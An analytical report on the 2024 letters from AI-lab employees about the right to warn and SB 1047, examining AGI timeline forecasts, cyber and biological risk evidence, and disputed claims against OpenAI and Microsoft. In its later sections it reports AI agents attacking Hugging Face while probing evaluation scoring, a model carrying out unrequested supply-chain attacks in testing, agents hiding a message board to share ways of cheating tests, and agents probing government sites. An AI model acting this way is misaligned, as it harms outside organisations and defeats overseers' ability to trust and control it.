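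The whistleblowers also accused Altman of inconsistency, since he had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed it. Kwon had already written that OpenAI wanted federal regulation and would leave states to deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. That position is compatible on paper with Altman's calls for regulation, but it is harder to take at face value because the federal bills OpenAI endorsed would have required nothing of the company. The letters can't establish whether OpenAI objected in bad faith, as Saunders and Kokotajlo suspected.

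### The September statement

The September 2024 statement is much shorter and calmer. Its signers wrote that the most powerful AI models "may soon pose severe risks," such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. According to Axios, they also said it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier AI companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place. They gave SB 1047 a limited endorsement, calling it "a meaningful step forward."

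As employees of these companies, the signers were well placed to know whether such tests were feasible, but they published no evidence for their claim. The nearest thing to evidence came from Anthropic, which reported in a July letter that it had applied its own testing policy to two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for a company able to train such models. In the same letter, Anthropic said the first launch had exposed many ambiguities in the policy, and it asked legislators to lower their expectations of precise, reproducible tests. The bill as passed still required companies to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, as far as was reasonably possible. Companies could certainly run tests in 2024, but it was much less clear whether they could rely on the results or whether outsiders could repeat the tests, and the signers did not address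 this.

Axios reported around 120 signers, while Tech.co, drawing on the San Francisco Standard, gave 113. People may have added their names later, or Axios may have rounded up. By the end of the month, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the bill's sponsors Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" among its supporters. That phrase is misleading if it refers to this list, because many of the signers had already left those companies.

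The most informative signers are the 37 of 113, about a third, who worked for companies opposing the bill. Fifteen worked at OpenAI, where four current employees had signed the June letter, all anonymously. Only three worked at Meta, where Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, vocally opposed the bill. Some of the September signers also withheld their names. Like the June signers, the 37 were a small fraction of the staff at their companies.

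Other signers risked less. Anthropic employees were supporting a bill that their chief executive had judged probably worthwhile. Leike had moved there from OpenAI, and Saunders and Kokotajlo, who also signed, had already said far worse about OpenAI, their former employer.

The September letter was easier for current employees to sign than the August letter. In August, Saunders and Kokotajlo accused one company, by name, of breaking its own safety rules and arguing in bad faith, and a current employee could hardly do that without expecting trouble. The September signers accused nobody and disclosed no test results or internal decisions, so their employers had little to object to under a confidentiality agreement, and people from rival companies could all agree to the same few sentences.

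However, readers have little basis for judging those sentences except who signed them. The August letter is angrier and at times overstated, but anyone can check its arguments against OpenAI's letter and the text of the bill. The September signers also did not address OpenAI's main objection, which was about whether California was the right government to require testing. They told Newsom that companies could and should test their models, which Kwon had not denied.

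## How soon did the letters say dangerous systems could arrive?

None of the three 2024 letters gives a date. The September statement comes closest, with the word "soon". Predictions such as AGI by 2027 come from Kokotajlo's own statements to the press, and several outlets reported them wrongly.

### The wording about time

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* does not say when dangerous systems could arrive. The risks it lists range from the "further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to human extinction. The first is already happening, as the word "existing" implies, but the letter gives no hint whether the last was five years away or fifty. Its only wording about time, such as "so long as" and "not yet regulated", concerns oversight, so someone who expected AGI in 2070 could have signed it.

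In August, Saunders and Kokotajlo came closer to giving a timescale. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* they wrote that "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built", which puts the danger some time after 22 August 2024 but sets no latest date. Much of their other language suggests they thought it was near. They described companies as "racing" and cited a paper in Science by 25 scientists about "extreme risks from upcoming, advanced AI systems". They also borrowed Anthropic's phrase about a "necessary window of time" for Congress to act, without saying how long the window was. But they also wrote of risks that future models "may ultimately present", and "ultimately" suggests they did not mean the next year.

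They also say that companies might create systems capable of helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons "along the way" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and would reach AGI itself only "if they succeed entirely". So even if we knew exactly when AGI would arrive, we would not know when the first dangerous system would.

Of the three letters, only the September one indicates how soon dangerous systems could arrive. Its signers wrote that models "may soon pose severe risks", a phrase Axios quoted. They hedged the prediction with "may", and it concerns risks, which can exist before anyone gets hurt.

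The more than one hundred employees of rival companies who signed probably could not have agreed on a date, since even two forecasters who worked closely together differed by eight years. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo now runs, reports that in mid-2024 he gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2027. Eli Lifland, who was soon to be his co-author, gave it an even chance by 2035. Lifland didn't sign the June letter.

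### What Kokotajlo told the New York Times

Kokotajlo believed there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity or do it catastrophic harm. Kevin Roose included both figures in the first report of the Right to Warn letter, published in the New York Times on 4 June 2024. Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’* and, the next day in the New York Post, Barrabi (2024), *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*, give them in nearly the same form.

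Roose described AGI as "a computer program capable of doing anything a human can", in a passage Platformer reproduced. That is broader than OpenAI's definition, which is limited to most economically valuable work.

Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%, so he thought it equally likely that AGI would not exist by then. Some outlets left out this uncertainty. Pubity (2024) reported that he "predicted that AGI would be achieved by 2027". According to Science Times' *OpenAI Employee Predicts Artificial Intelligence Will Soon Achieve AGI, Catastrophically Harm Humanity* (2024), he had become convinced of it.

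Both outlets also misreported the second number. They described it as a 70% chance that AI would destroy or end humanity, leaving out the less extreme outcomes it also covered. The 70% estimate also has no deadline. A reader who saw "AGI by 2027" next to "70% chance of doom" could easily conclude that Kokotajlo gave humanity a 30% chance of surviving the decade, which he had not said. Multiplying the two numbers to get 35% is also wrong, because catastrophe could come long after AGI.

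The press accounts also give a misleading idea of where Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast came from. Fox Business reported that he had once expected AGI by 2050 and changed his mind after seeing how quickly the technology was advancing. Science Times put the change after he joined OpenAI in 2022, which suggests that something he saw inside the company shocked him. But a history compiled by the AI Futures Project shows that most of the change came before he worked there. His estimate was about 2050 in early 2020, 2029 by August 2021 and 2027 in December 2022. At most two years of that 23-year drop came after he joined, and we can't tell exactly how much, because the group gives his start date as early 2022 in one entry and late 2022 in another.

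Saunders also gave a rough date outside the letters, telling the Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that it was plausible someone could build AGI in as little as three years. "Plausible" is a weaker claim than an even chance, so Saunders and his co-author on the August letter may have disagreed about timing.

### How his forecast has moved since

The dates below are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened by then. All but the last come from the AI Futures Project's history.

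| When he gave the forecast | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. The group now counts a system as AGI if it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but Kokotajlo's older statements used looser definitions. In November 2023, for example, he estimated when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely.

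Kokotajlo became associated with the year 2027 partly because of *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with Alexander and colleagues in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development and overtake human abilities. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year (the mode), and in November 2025 they added a note explaining that their medians were somewhat later.

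The most likely year for AGI to arrive can be earlier than the median. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% during 2027, and 10% in each of the next few years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the forecaster still thinks AGI probably won't arrive by the end of that year, because the total chance by then is only 35%. The total reaches 45% by the end of 2028 and passes 50% during 2029, which makes 2029 the median.

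When the AI Futures Project published new estimates around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says he "rolled back" his timeline. The group complained that such stories compared its old mode with its new median, and that some mistook Lifland's later dates for Kokotajlo's. The complaint is fair, but the reporters were right that his forecast had moved later. By the group's own figures, his median went from 2028 to the end of 2030 within nine months of the scenario's publication.

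The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the group's median dates for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier. The main evidence was METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he also lowered the horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one, at an 80% success rate. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate.

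The group's second update of 2026 relies less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough. The method it prefers starts from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Kokotajlo estimated the present uplift at 2x, meaning that programmers work twice as fast with AI. The gain over working without AI is therefore 1.
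2. He assumed that this gain doubles every five months.
3. He guessed that AI could replace the programmers entirely once uplift reached about 20x, a gain of 19.
4. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or roughly 21 months.

The result depends heavily on the first step. An experiment by METR found a speed-up of only 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought these numbers were too low because AI enthusiasts were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest possible value, and keeping the other guesses unchanged gives about 44 months. Two of his inputs also draw on surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up, and he suspected that they overestimated it.

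In the update, the group forecasts what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing them down. Its earlier forecasts were unclear on this point.

According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, by late November 2026 Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that there would be AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, the other researcher in the conversation, put it at around 20%. Later in his summary, Patel writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". He may, but a better-than-even chance of expert-beating AIs before 2029 doesn't imply it, and this looks like the mistake of June 2024 again. According to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's summary of another recent interview, he gives superintelligence about a 50% chance by 2029.

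In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi disagrees with a still newer forecast from the group. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, which implies that the group put it higher. Automated research is a different milestone from AGI, and a much larger group of lab employees raised it in a July 2026 letter.

Kokotajlo's 2024 forecast now looks about one or two years early by his own later estimates. A single outcome can't disprove a forecast of an even chance, and the year he named had not begun at the end of November 2026. The 70% figure has changed less than the dates have. Sözcü still reports about 70% as the chance that the current course, which governments could still change, ends in a catastrophe such as extinction.

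### Cyberattacks: was "soon" right?

Kokotajlo's forecasts are about AGI, but the September signers named two narrower dangers, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. We can compare both with what happened over the next two years.

Many informed people in 2024 doubted that dangerous systems were close. Platformer wrote in June that the harms from language models over the past year had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". House Science Committee Democrats told Wiener there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. They also thought SB 1047 relied on safety tests that didn't exist yet.

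The best available measure of "severe" is SB 1047's "critical harm", which the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* puts at mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A model could meet that description without acting alone, because it only had to "materially enable" such harm.

OpenAI provided the clearest evidence on cyberattacks. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model received the top rating, Critical, in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the level below, as a precaution. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, eight days short of two years after the September 2024 statement.

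This strongly supports "soon", if soon means within about two years and the claim is about what models can do. OpenAI, the company that made the judgement, had opposed SB 1047, and it then had to restrict access to its own product. But the rating describes a capability, and OpenAI based it on its own tests. It doesn't show that anybody has attacked a power grid with Astra, and the version OpenAI released to the public refuses advanced cyber requests.

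The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks reach many victims at once by tampering with software those victims rely on. Nobody had asked Astra to carry out such an attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the task.

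The result shows that the model will sometimes use these skills without being told to, which a capability rating can't show. The September signers wrote about cyberattacks in general and did not mention a model attacking on its own initiative. The whole test took place in a simulation without the model's usual safeguards, so we can't read 29.2% as the chance that Astra would do the same to a real company.

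AI agents have attacked real companies too. In a statement of 3 September 2026 on the New York State Assembly's website, the sponsors of state AI laws cited reports of agents "hacking companies in the real world" and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part after an evaluation of their cyber abilities went wrong. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

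That was a serious security failure, but it wasn't the harm the signers named, because Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure like a water supply or a hospital network, and nobody died. By late 2026, models posed the cyber risk the signers had warned of, but the kind of disaster they feared had not happened.

### Biological weapons: a less certain answer

The evidence on biology starts earlier and is harder to interpret. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, treating ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology. Both companies called these decisions precautions, and neither claimed to have shown that its model could give a novice that much help.

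By June 2025, an expert group advising California had also concluded that evidence of such risks from novices "has grown" in the three months since its draft report, according to a California State Senate press release for SB 53.

Within ten months of the September statement, two of the main companies were acting as if "soon" had arrived. Whether it had depends on how you read the word "risk". If a company that knows its model well can't rule out that it would help someone make a weapon, that is a risk in the ordinary sense. But what a company can rule out depends partly on how good its tests are, and a company with poor tests would be unable to rule out many things.

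Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of biology tasks with either help from AI models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The main measure was completion of the whole series, which 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five people) achieved. The difference was not significant.

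This is the best evidence against the claim that AI had already made biological weapons easier for beginners by mid-2025, when the trial took place. It is weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because only nine of the 153 people finished, and with so few, even a fairly large effect would be hard to see. People with AI also did slightly better on most of the tasks, by margins that could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with a model from 2026.

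They also studied only novices. For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic was more worried about people with money and expertise. It wrote in the system card, the safety report published with the model, that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is a firmer statement than the precaution of 2025, but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its next threshold, which concerns help with *novel* chemical or biological weapons.

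The September signers warned of "expanded access to biological weapons". Read literally, that means more people could get them, which fits novices better than well-funded groups, who may already have had other routes. Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 therefore supports a slightly different warning. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which bears on the signers' actual warning, found no clear effect, though its models were about a year out of date when Anthropic published its finding.

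## Which claims rested on information the public could not check?

Most of the evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons came after the letters. In 2024, readers had to judge the signers' claims on what was already public, and for some claims that was little more than a former employee's word.

The June signers described no specific incident and the September signers accused nobody, so most of the claims outsiders could try to check are in the August letter. In it, Saunders and Kokotajlo listed their complaints against OpenAI.

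| Kind of claim | Claim | Support in 2024 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public record | Bing's chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, threatened users | Published conversations | No real dispute |
| Public record | Prominent safety researchers left OpenAI | Their own announcements | No real dispute |
| First-hand, later documented | OpenAI threatened the vested equity of people who would not sign its exit papers | Leaked company documents | OpenAI had already withdrawn the terms |
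| Disputed | GPT-4 reached users in India too early, against OpenAI's safety procedures | Kokotajlo's account, which Microsoft denied | Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 there |
| Disputed in part | OpenAI suffered a major security breach while claiming strict controls | A New York Times report | OpenAI accepted that the breach happened, but not its critics' description of it |
| Disputed | OpenAI fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns | The colleague's account, which OpenAI denied | Unresolved |
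| Undisclosed information | AI companies know important things about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks that the public doesn't | The June signers' word | Companies have published some of it |

Saunders and Kokotajlo linked every complaint to a public source, which makes the list look better documented than it was, because two of the links lead back to accounts by former employees. The link for the India claim leads to the New York Times report of 4 June, in which Kokotajlo himself makes the claim. The link for OpenAI's firing of Aschenbrenner leads to a Business Insider article about an interview with Aschenbrenner. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, also cited the New York Times report when they wrote to Altman.

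### Claims with a public record

The complaint about Bing is the easiest to check. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine in February 2023, and users soon published alarming conversations with it. Fortune (2023) printed one in which the chatbot told a user in India named Gupta, "You are alone and powerless." Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, didn't deny that such things happened and said he was glad they were being discussed openly, because nobody could have discovered this behaviour in a laboratory.

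OpenAI's share of the blame is less clear. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote accurately that OpenAI "provided technology" for the chatbot, but they left out the warning.

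Anyone could also read the resignation posts, but it was harder for outsiders to tell whether Leike was right that products had pushed safety aside. Two years later Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI safety employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that it had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products, Piedmont Exedra reported. Her testimony supports Leike's complaint, although she had also left because she couldn't see a way to do the work she cared about there.

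Only insiders knew about OpenAI's threat to departing employees' equity until Vox obtained the exit papers, which forbade the people who signed them to mention it. This is the best example of a complaint about OpenAI that the public could not check at first and that turned out to be true. It is a reason to take the company's other critics seriously, though it doesn't show that they were right about everything else.

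### GPT-4 in India

It took almost two years to settle part of Kokotajlo's claim about India, and the rest is still open. He first made the claim cautiously, saying in the New York Times report, as Platformer describes it, that "some employees" were worried Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly.

By August his account was firmer and more detailed. He told The Markup that Microsoft had deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without approval, and that he had witnessed this breach of the safety rules. That month he and Saunders wrote in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that GPT-4 "was deployed prematurely in India in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures." They no longer mentioned what some employees believed, although they linked only to the June report.

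Microsoft denied it. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told the New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4.

Fortune reported in February 2023 that an earlier version of the chatbot had disturbed Gupta months before the main launch. Semafor noted that Microsoft had not at first revealed that it tested the chatbot in India. A careful reader in June 2024 could therefore learn that a test had taken place and that some of it had gone badly, but not which model Microsoft had used or whether anybody had approved it.

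Microsoft had also described the approval procedure in a response to the British government, which AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates to 26 October 2023. It said that it ran a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. If a model reached a capability level the two companies had agreed on, the board had to review it before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include putting it into another company's product. Microsoft said that this process dated from 2021 and that the board had reviewed GPT-4.

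If the India test used GPT-4, then on a plain reading of this description the board should have reviewed the model first. Microsoft did not say when the GPT-4 review took place, so its statement could be true even if the review came after the test. It also didn't say whether a trial with a few thousand people counted as a release. Some of its managers saw testing on the public as a normal part of development. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". But if the board was meant to find out what a model could do before the public used it, a trial with real users before the review would defeat much of that purpose.

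In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises what they found:

- Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the joint safety board.
- OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.
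- Altman did not mention the test at a meeting of OpenAI's own board. Tasha McCauley, a board member, heard about it informally afterwards.
- Jacob Hilton, one of the June signers, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored."

According to Madhyamam, Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, which it had earlier denied. Kokotajlo was right on this point. The newspaper was summarising another publication's work, so the date of the confirmation is less certain than the confirmation itself.

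Microsoft's confirmation covers the model but not the missing approval. The evidence for the missing approval is the New Yorker's reporting and what former OpenAI staff have said. Madhyamam's summary says both that OpenAI advised against the test and that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it. Both can be true if "leadership" means the board of directors.

McCauley later testified in Musk's lawsuit that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." That fits the New Yorker's account of the meeting, but Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony does not mention India. The jury rejected the lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told the board in 2022.

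The new evidence also makes Microsoft look most at fault. Saunders and Kokotajlo cited the India test as a reason to distrust OpenAI, without mentioning Microsoft in that sentence. According to the New Yorker, Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice. The remaining complaint against OpenAI is that it did little when Microsoft ignored the procedure and that its board found out by accident. That is still serious, because a safety board offers little protection if a partner can bypass it without consequences.

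Kokotajlo told The Markup that SB 1047 would either have prevented the deployment or led an employee to report it promptly. A prompt report is plausible, because the final bill protected staff who reported a breach of a developer's safety duties. An OpenAI employee could have gone to the attorney general if the company's safety plan had included the joint review. It is harder to see how the bill would have prevented the test, since OpenAI's own advice apparently had not stopped it.

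### The security breach and the firing

In their letter, Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted "a major security breach" with Altman's statement to the Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI had "strict internal security controls". The New York Times had reported the breach on 4 July 2024, seven weeks before the letter. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and stole details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

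OpenAI told its staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and informed its board, but it did not tell the public or the police. Its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was acting alone, with no ties to a foreign government.

Altman reassured senators about security a few weeks after his company had told its staff about a breach. The senators couldn't have known about it, and employees who did know would have had to break their confidentiality agreements to correct the impression he gave. A company with good security can still lose some messages, so the breach doesn't prove that the controls were lax. But the episode shows that a company can reassure the public while withholding a fact that would complicate its assurances.

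Saunders and Kokotajlo also mentioned "a series of other internal security concerns" without describing any. That September, Saunders gave the Senate subcommittee an example, testifying that for long periods, weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Nobody outside the company could check this either, but it was specific enough for senators to ask OpenAI about it.

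The claim about the fired colleague concerns Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI dismissed him because of his security memo. OpenAI said it fired him for a leak. According to Zvi, the leak was a brainstorming document that Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. Aschenbrenner says that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about "planning for AGI in 2027-2028". He considered that already public, because OpenAI had announced a similar schedule when it set up the Superalignment team.

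In July, OpenAI denied firing Aschenbrenner over the memo, telling the New York Times that it appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation." Seven weeks later, Saunders and Kokotajlo stated as fact that the company had fired him "in part for raising concerns about security practices," without mentioning the denial. They may have heard more from colleagues, but they gave readers no sign of it.

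In Zvi's summary, Aschenbrenner wrote the memo first, and then a major security incident prompted him to show it to the board. But OpenAI told the New York Times that it had dealt with the 2023 breach, and informed the board, before he joined. If both accounts are accurate, he was talking about a second incident that the summary doesn't describe. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether there were two incidents or someone has the order wrong.

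### Did the signers have secret evidence about timing?

The June signers said AI companies hold "substantial non-public information," and some of them had presumably seen it. They did not describe any of it, so readers could not tell whether it was frightening, reassuring or unimportant.

The letters contain no evidence that the signers had seen a secret model and concluded that dangerous AI was close. None of the three cites unpublished findings about model capabilities, such as test results, to support a claim about timing. The June signers made no prediction that needed support. Saunders and Kokotajlo relied on public sources, such as Altman's remark that the worst case could be "lights out for all of us", and the September signers gave no evidence for the word "soon".

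In November 2023 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI researchers had warned the board of an AI breakthrough shortly before it fired Altman. Warren and Trahan cited that story in a footnote to their letter. The signers of the 2024 letters did not mention it, even to say that they couldn't comment.

The signers may still have known something they did not disclose. A confidentiality agreement would have stopped them from publishing test results, so the absence of results from a letter is weak evidence that none existed. The August letter is more informative, because Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote in it that "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built." They are unlikely to have written this if they believed OpenAI was hiding a dangerous model, especially in a letter asking for regulation. But Saunders had left in February and Kokotajlo in April, so their direct knowledge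 was at least four months old.

The secrets the employees cared about seem to have been mostly about conduct, such as skipped reviews, weak security and pressure on staff. Insiders can have good evidence that a company breaks its own rules without knowing when AGI will arrive. The press often reported claims about conduct alongside AGI forecasts, and a reader could easily give Kokotajlo's forecast more authority than it deserved because he had been right about the equity papers.

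### Were the charges thin?

On the day the June letter appeared, Casey Newton of Platformer warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. The only specific complaint he could find in the New York Times report was Kokotajlo's remark about Bing, which Microsoft denied. Newton also thought that signers of such letters failed to connect their worries to particular products and decisions, and had "surprisingly little to say" about what safe development would look like in practice.

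Newton himself gave the best reply, that the signers' agreements forbade them to say more. Other former staff have described how such agreements worked. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email releasing him from his non-disparagement agreement. He wanted to say so publicly, but noticed that he still wasn't allowed to acknowledge that the agreement had existed, so he had to write back and ask for permission. In comments Zvi also collected, Jeffrey Ladish recalled wondering why so few staff had explained the 2023 board crisis. He had attributed it mostly to social pressure, but later concluded that the agreements were probably a bigger factor.

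The reply explains why the signers did not publish test results or internal emails, but not why they said so little about public matters. Newton contrasted their letter with Aschenbrenner's 165-page paper, published the same day, on the path from GPT-4 to superintelligence and its dangers. Newton found many of the paper's hypotheses untestable but thought it gave a more complete view of the problem. Aschenbrenner had presumably made similar confidentiality promises to OpenAI, so a former employee could evidently write in detail without breaking them.

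The August letter supports Newton here. Two of the June signers, still under the same confidentiality agreements, listed specific complaints with a source for each. They had more to cite by then, because the New York Times had since reported the security breach. In June, thirteen people from two companies also had to agree on every word, and they were asking for the right to give details later. A long list of accusations against OpenAI would have made it harder for Nanda to sign, since he wanted the appeal to cover every company.

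The charges contained few specifics, and the agreements only partly excuse that. Newton's criticism would have been more damaging if the signers had asked readers to accept a particular danger on trust, but they asked for a way to have concerns checked. Kokotajlo told The Markup that he wanted employees to be able to report to independent experts who could judge whether a concern was justified, and he expected some worried employees to be wrong.

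### How much is a signature worth?

Readers can still learn something from a signature when the signer can't say why they signed. How much they can learn depends on who else would have signed.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular insider has seen something alarming that the public doesn't know about. An insider who has seen such a thing would sign a warning with probability 0.9. An insider who has only the public evidence would sign with probability 0.6, because the public evidence is worrying too. Now imagine 100 such insiders:

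1. Twenty have seen something alarming, and 18 of them sign.
2. Eighty have only public evidence, and 48 of them sign.
3. There are 66 signatures, and 18 of them come from people who have seen something alarming. That is about 27%.

The signature raises the reader's estimate of the chance that the signer has something secret to report, but only from 20% to 27%, because most people with nothing secret to report would also have signed. Nanda says he was one of those people. His signature is good evidence that he supports whistleblowing, but no evidence of a hidden danger.

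These probabilities are far too high for the 2024 letters, since only a small share of staff signed any of them. But how much a signature should change the reader's estimate depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 1.5 in the example. If 3% of alarmed insiders would sign and 1% of the others, the ratio is 3 and a signature raises the estimate from 20% to 43%. The absence of a signature would lower it only from 20% to 19.7%. Critics correctly pointed out that most employees hadn't signed, but this is little evidence of what any of those employees had seen.

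Signing a letter at personal risk can be stronger evidence that the signer had inside information, because someone with only public evidence has less reason to take the risk. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* reproduces part of the New York Times report, in which Kokotajlo says that several current employees kept their names off the letter because they feared retaliation. Kokotajlo had been ready to give up most of his family's wealth, and a reader could reasonably count that for more than an ordinary signature. But most of the change in his forecast came before he joined OpenAI, so he might have made the same sacrifice without having seen anything secret about its models.

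The thirteen signatures on the June letter were not independent evidence. Suppose that either all the signers had seen the same alarming thing or none had. If each had decided independently whether to sign, the original ratio of 1.5 would raise the reader's probability that they had seen it from 20% to about 98%. But Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised the group, and several members had worked on safety at the same company and probably shared many opinions. Their thirteen signatures may therefore provide little more evidence than two or three would.

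### Do companies volunteer what they know?

The June signers made one claim about secrecy that outsiders can test. They wrote that they did not think AI companies "can all be relied upon" to share information voluntarily. Because of the word "all", one unreliable company would be enough to support the claim. It is more useful to ask how long companies take to tell the public when something goes wrong, and the incidents of 2026 provide some dates to compare with the older cases.

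| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India | 2022 | An allegation in June 2024, with confirmation apparently in April 2026 |
| A hacker got into OpenAI's messaging system | Early 2023 | July 2024 |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents swapped ideas for cheating on a test | May and June 2026 | By 10 August 2026 |
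| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | Summer 2026 | Late September 2026 |

In the first two cases, the company knew what had happened and kept quiet, for more than a year about the breach and for longer about India. Journalists revealed both with help from former employees. These cases support the signers, although OpenAI could argue that many companies do not disclose minor breaches that involve no customer data.

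The 2026 gaps are shorter and harder to interpret. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed the three break-ins, the earliest of which had happened more than three months before, in April. But the agency's dates don't show when Anthropic noticed the break-ins, so the public can't tell whether it disclosed them promptly or had known since April and waited.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that a group of AI models had set up a secret message board and were using it to share ways of cheating on cybersecurity tests. During those weeks OpenAI was not withholding the information from the public, and a protected right to warn wouldn't have helped, because employees can't report what nobody has noticed.

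The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, and the company disclosed it on the 16th, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's August coverage. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had disclosed that its agents probed government websites over the summer. The disclosure came weeks or months after the probing, and it is again unclear from the reported dates how much of that time passed before OpenAI knew.

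In all three 2026 cases the company eventually described its own failure, which is better than what OpenAI did about the 2023 breach or Microsoft about the India test. The companies may have done so because an organisation that an AI system breaks into can go public first, rather than out of goodwill. In 2023, nobody outside OpenAI was likely to announce that a hacker had read its staff's messages.

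The table can't show how often companies stay silent, because it includes only incidents that somebody has disclosed. The two older cases are good evidence for the signers' claim that some companies won't volunteer bad news. The 2026 cases show that a company may not know what its own systems have done, a problem the signers did not raise.

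## How did OpenAI and the other AI companies respond?

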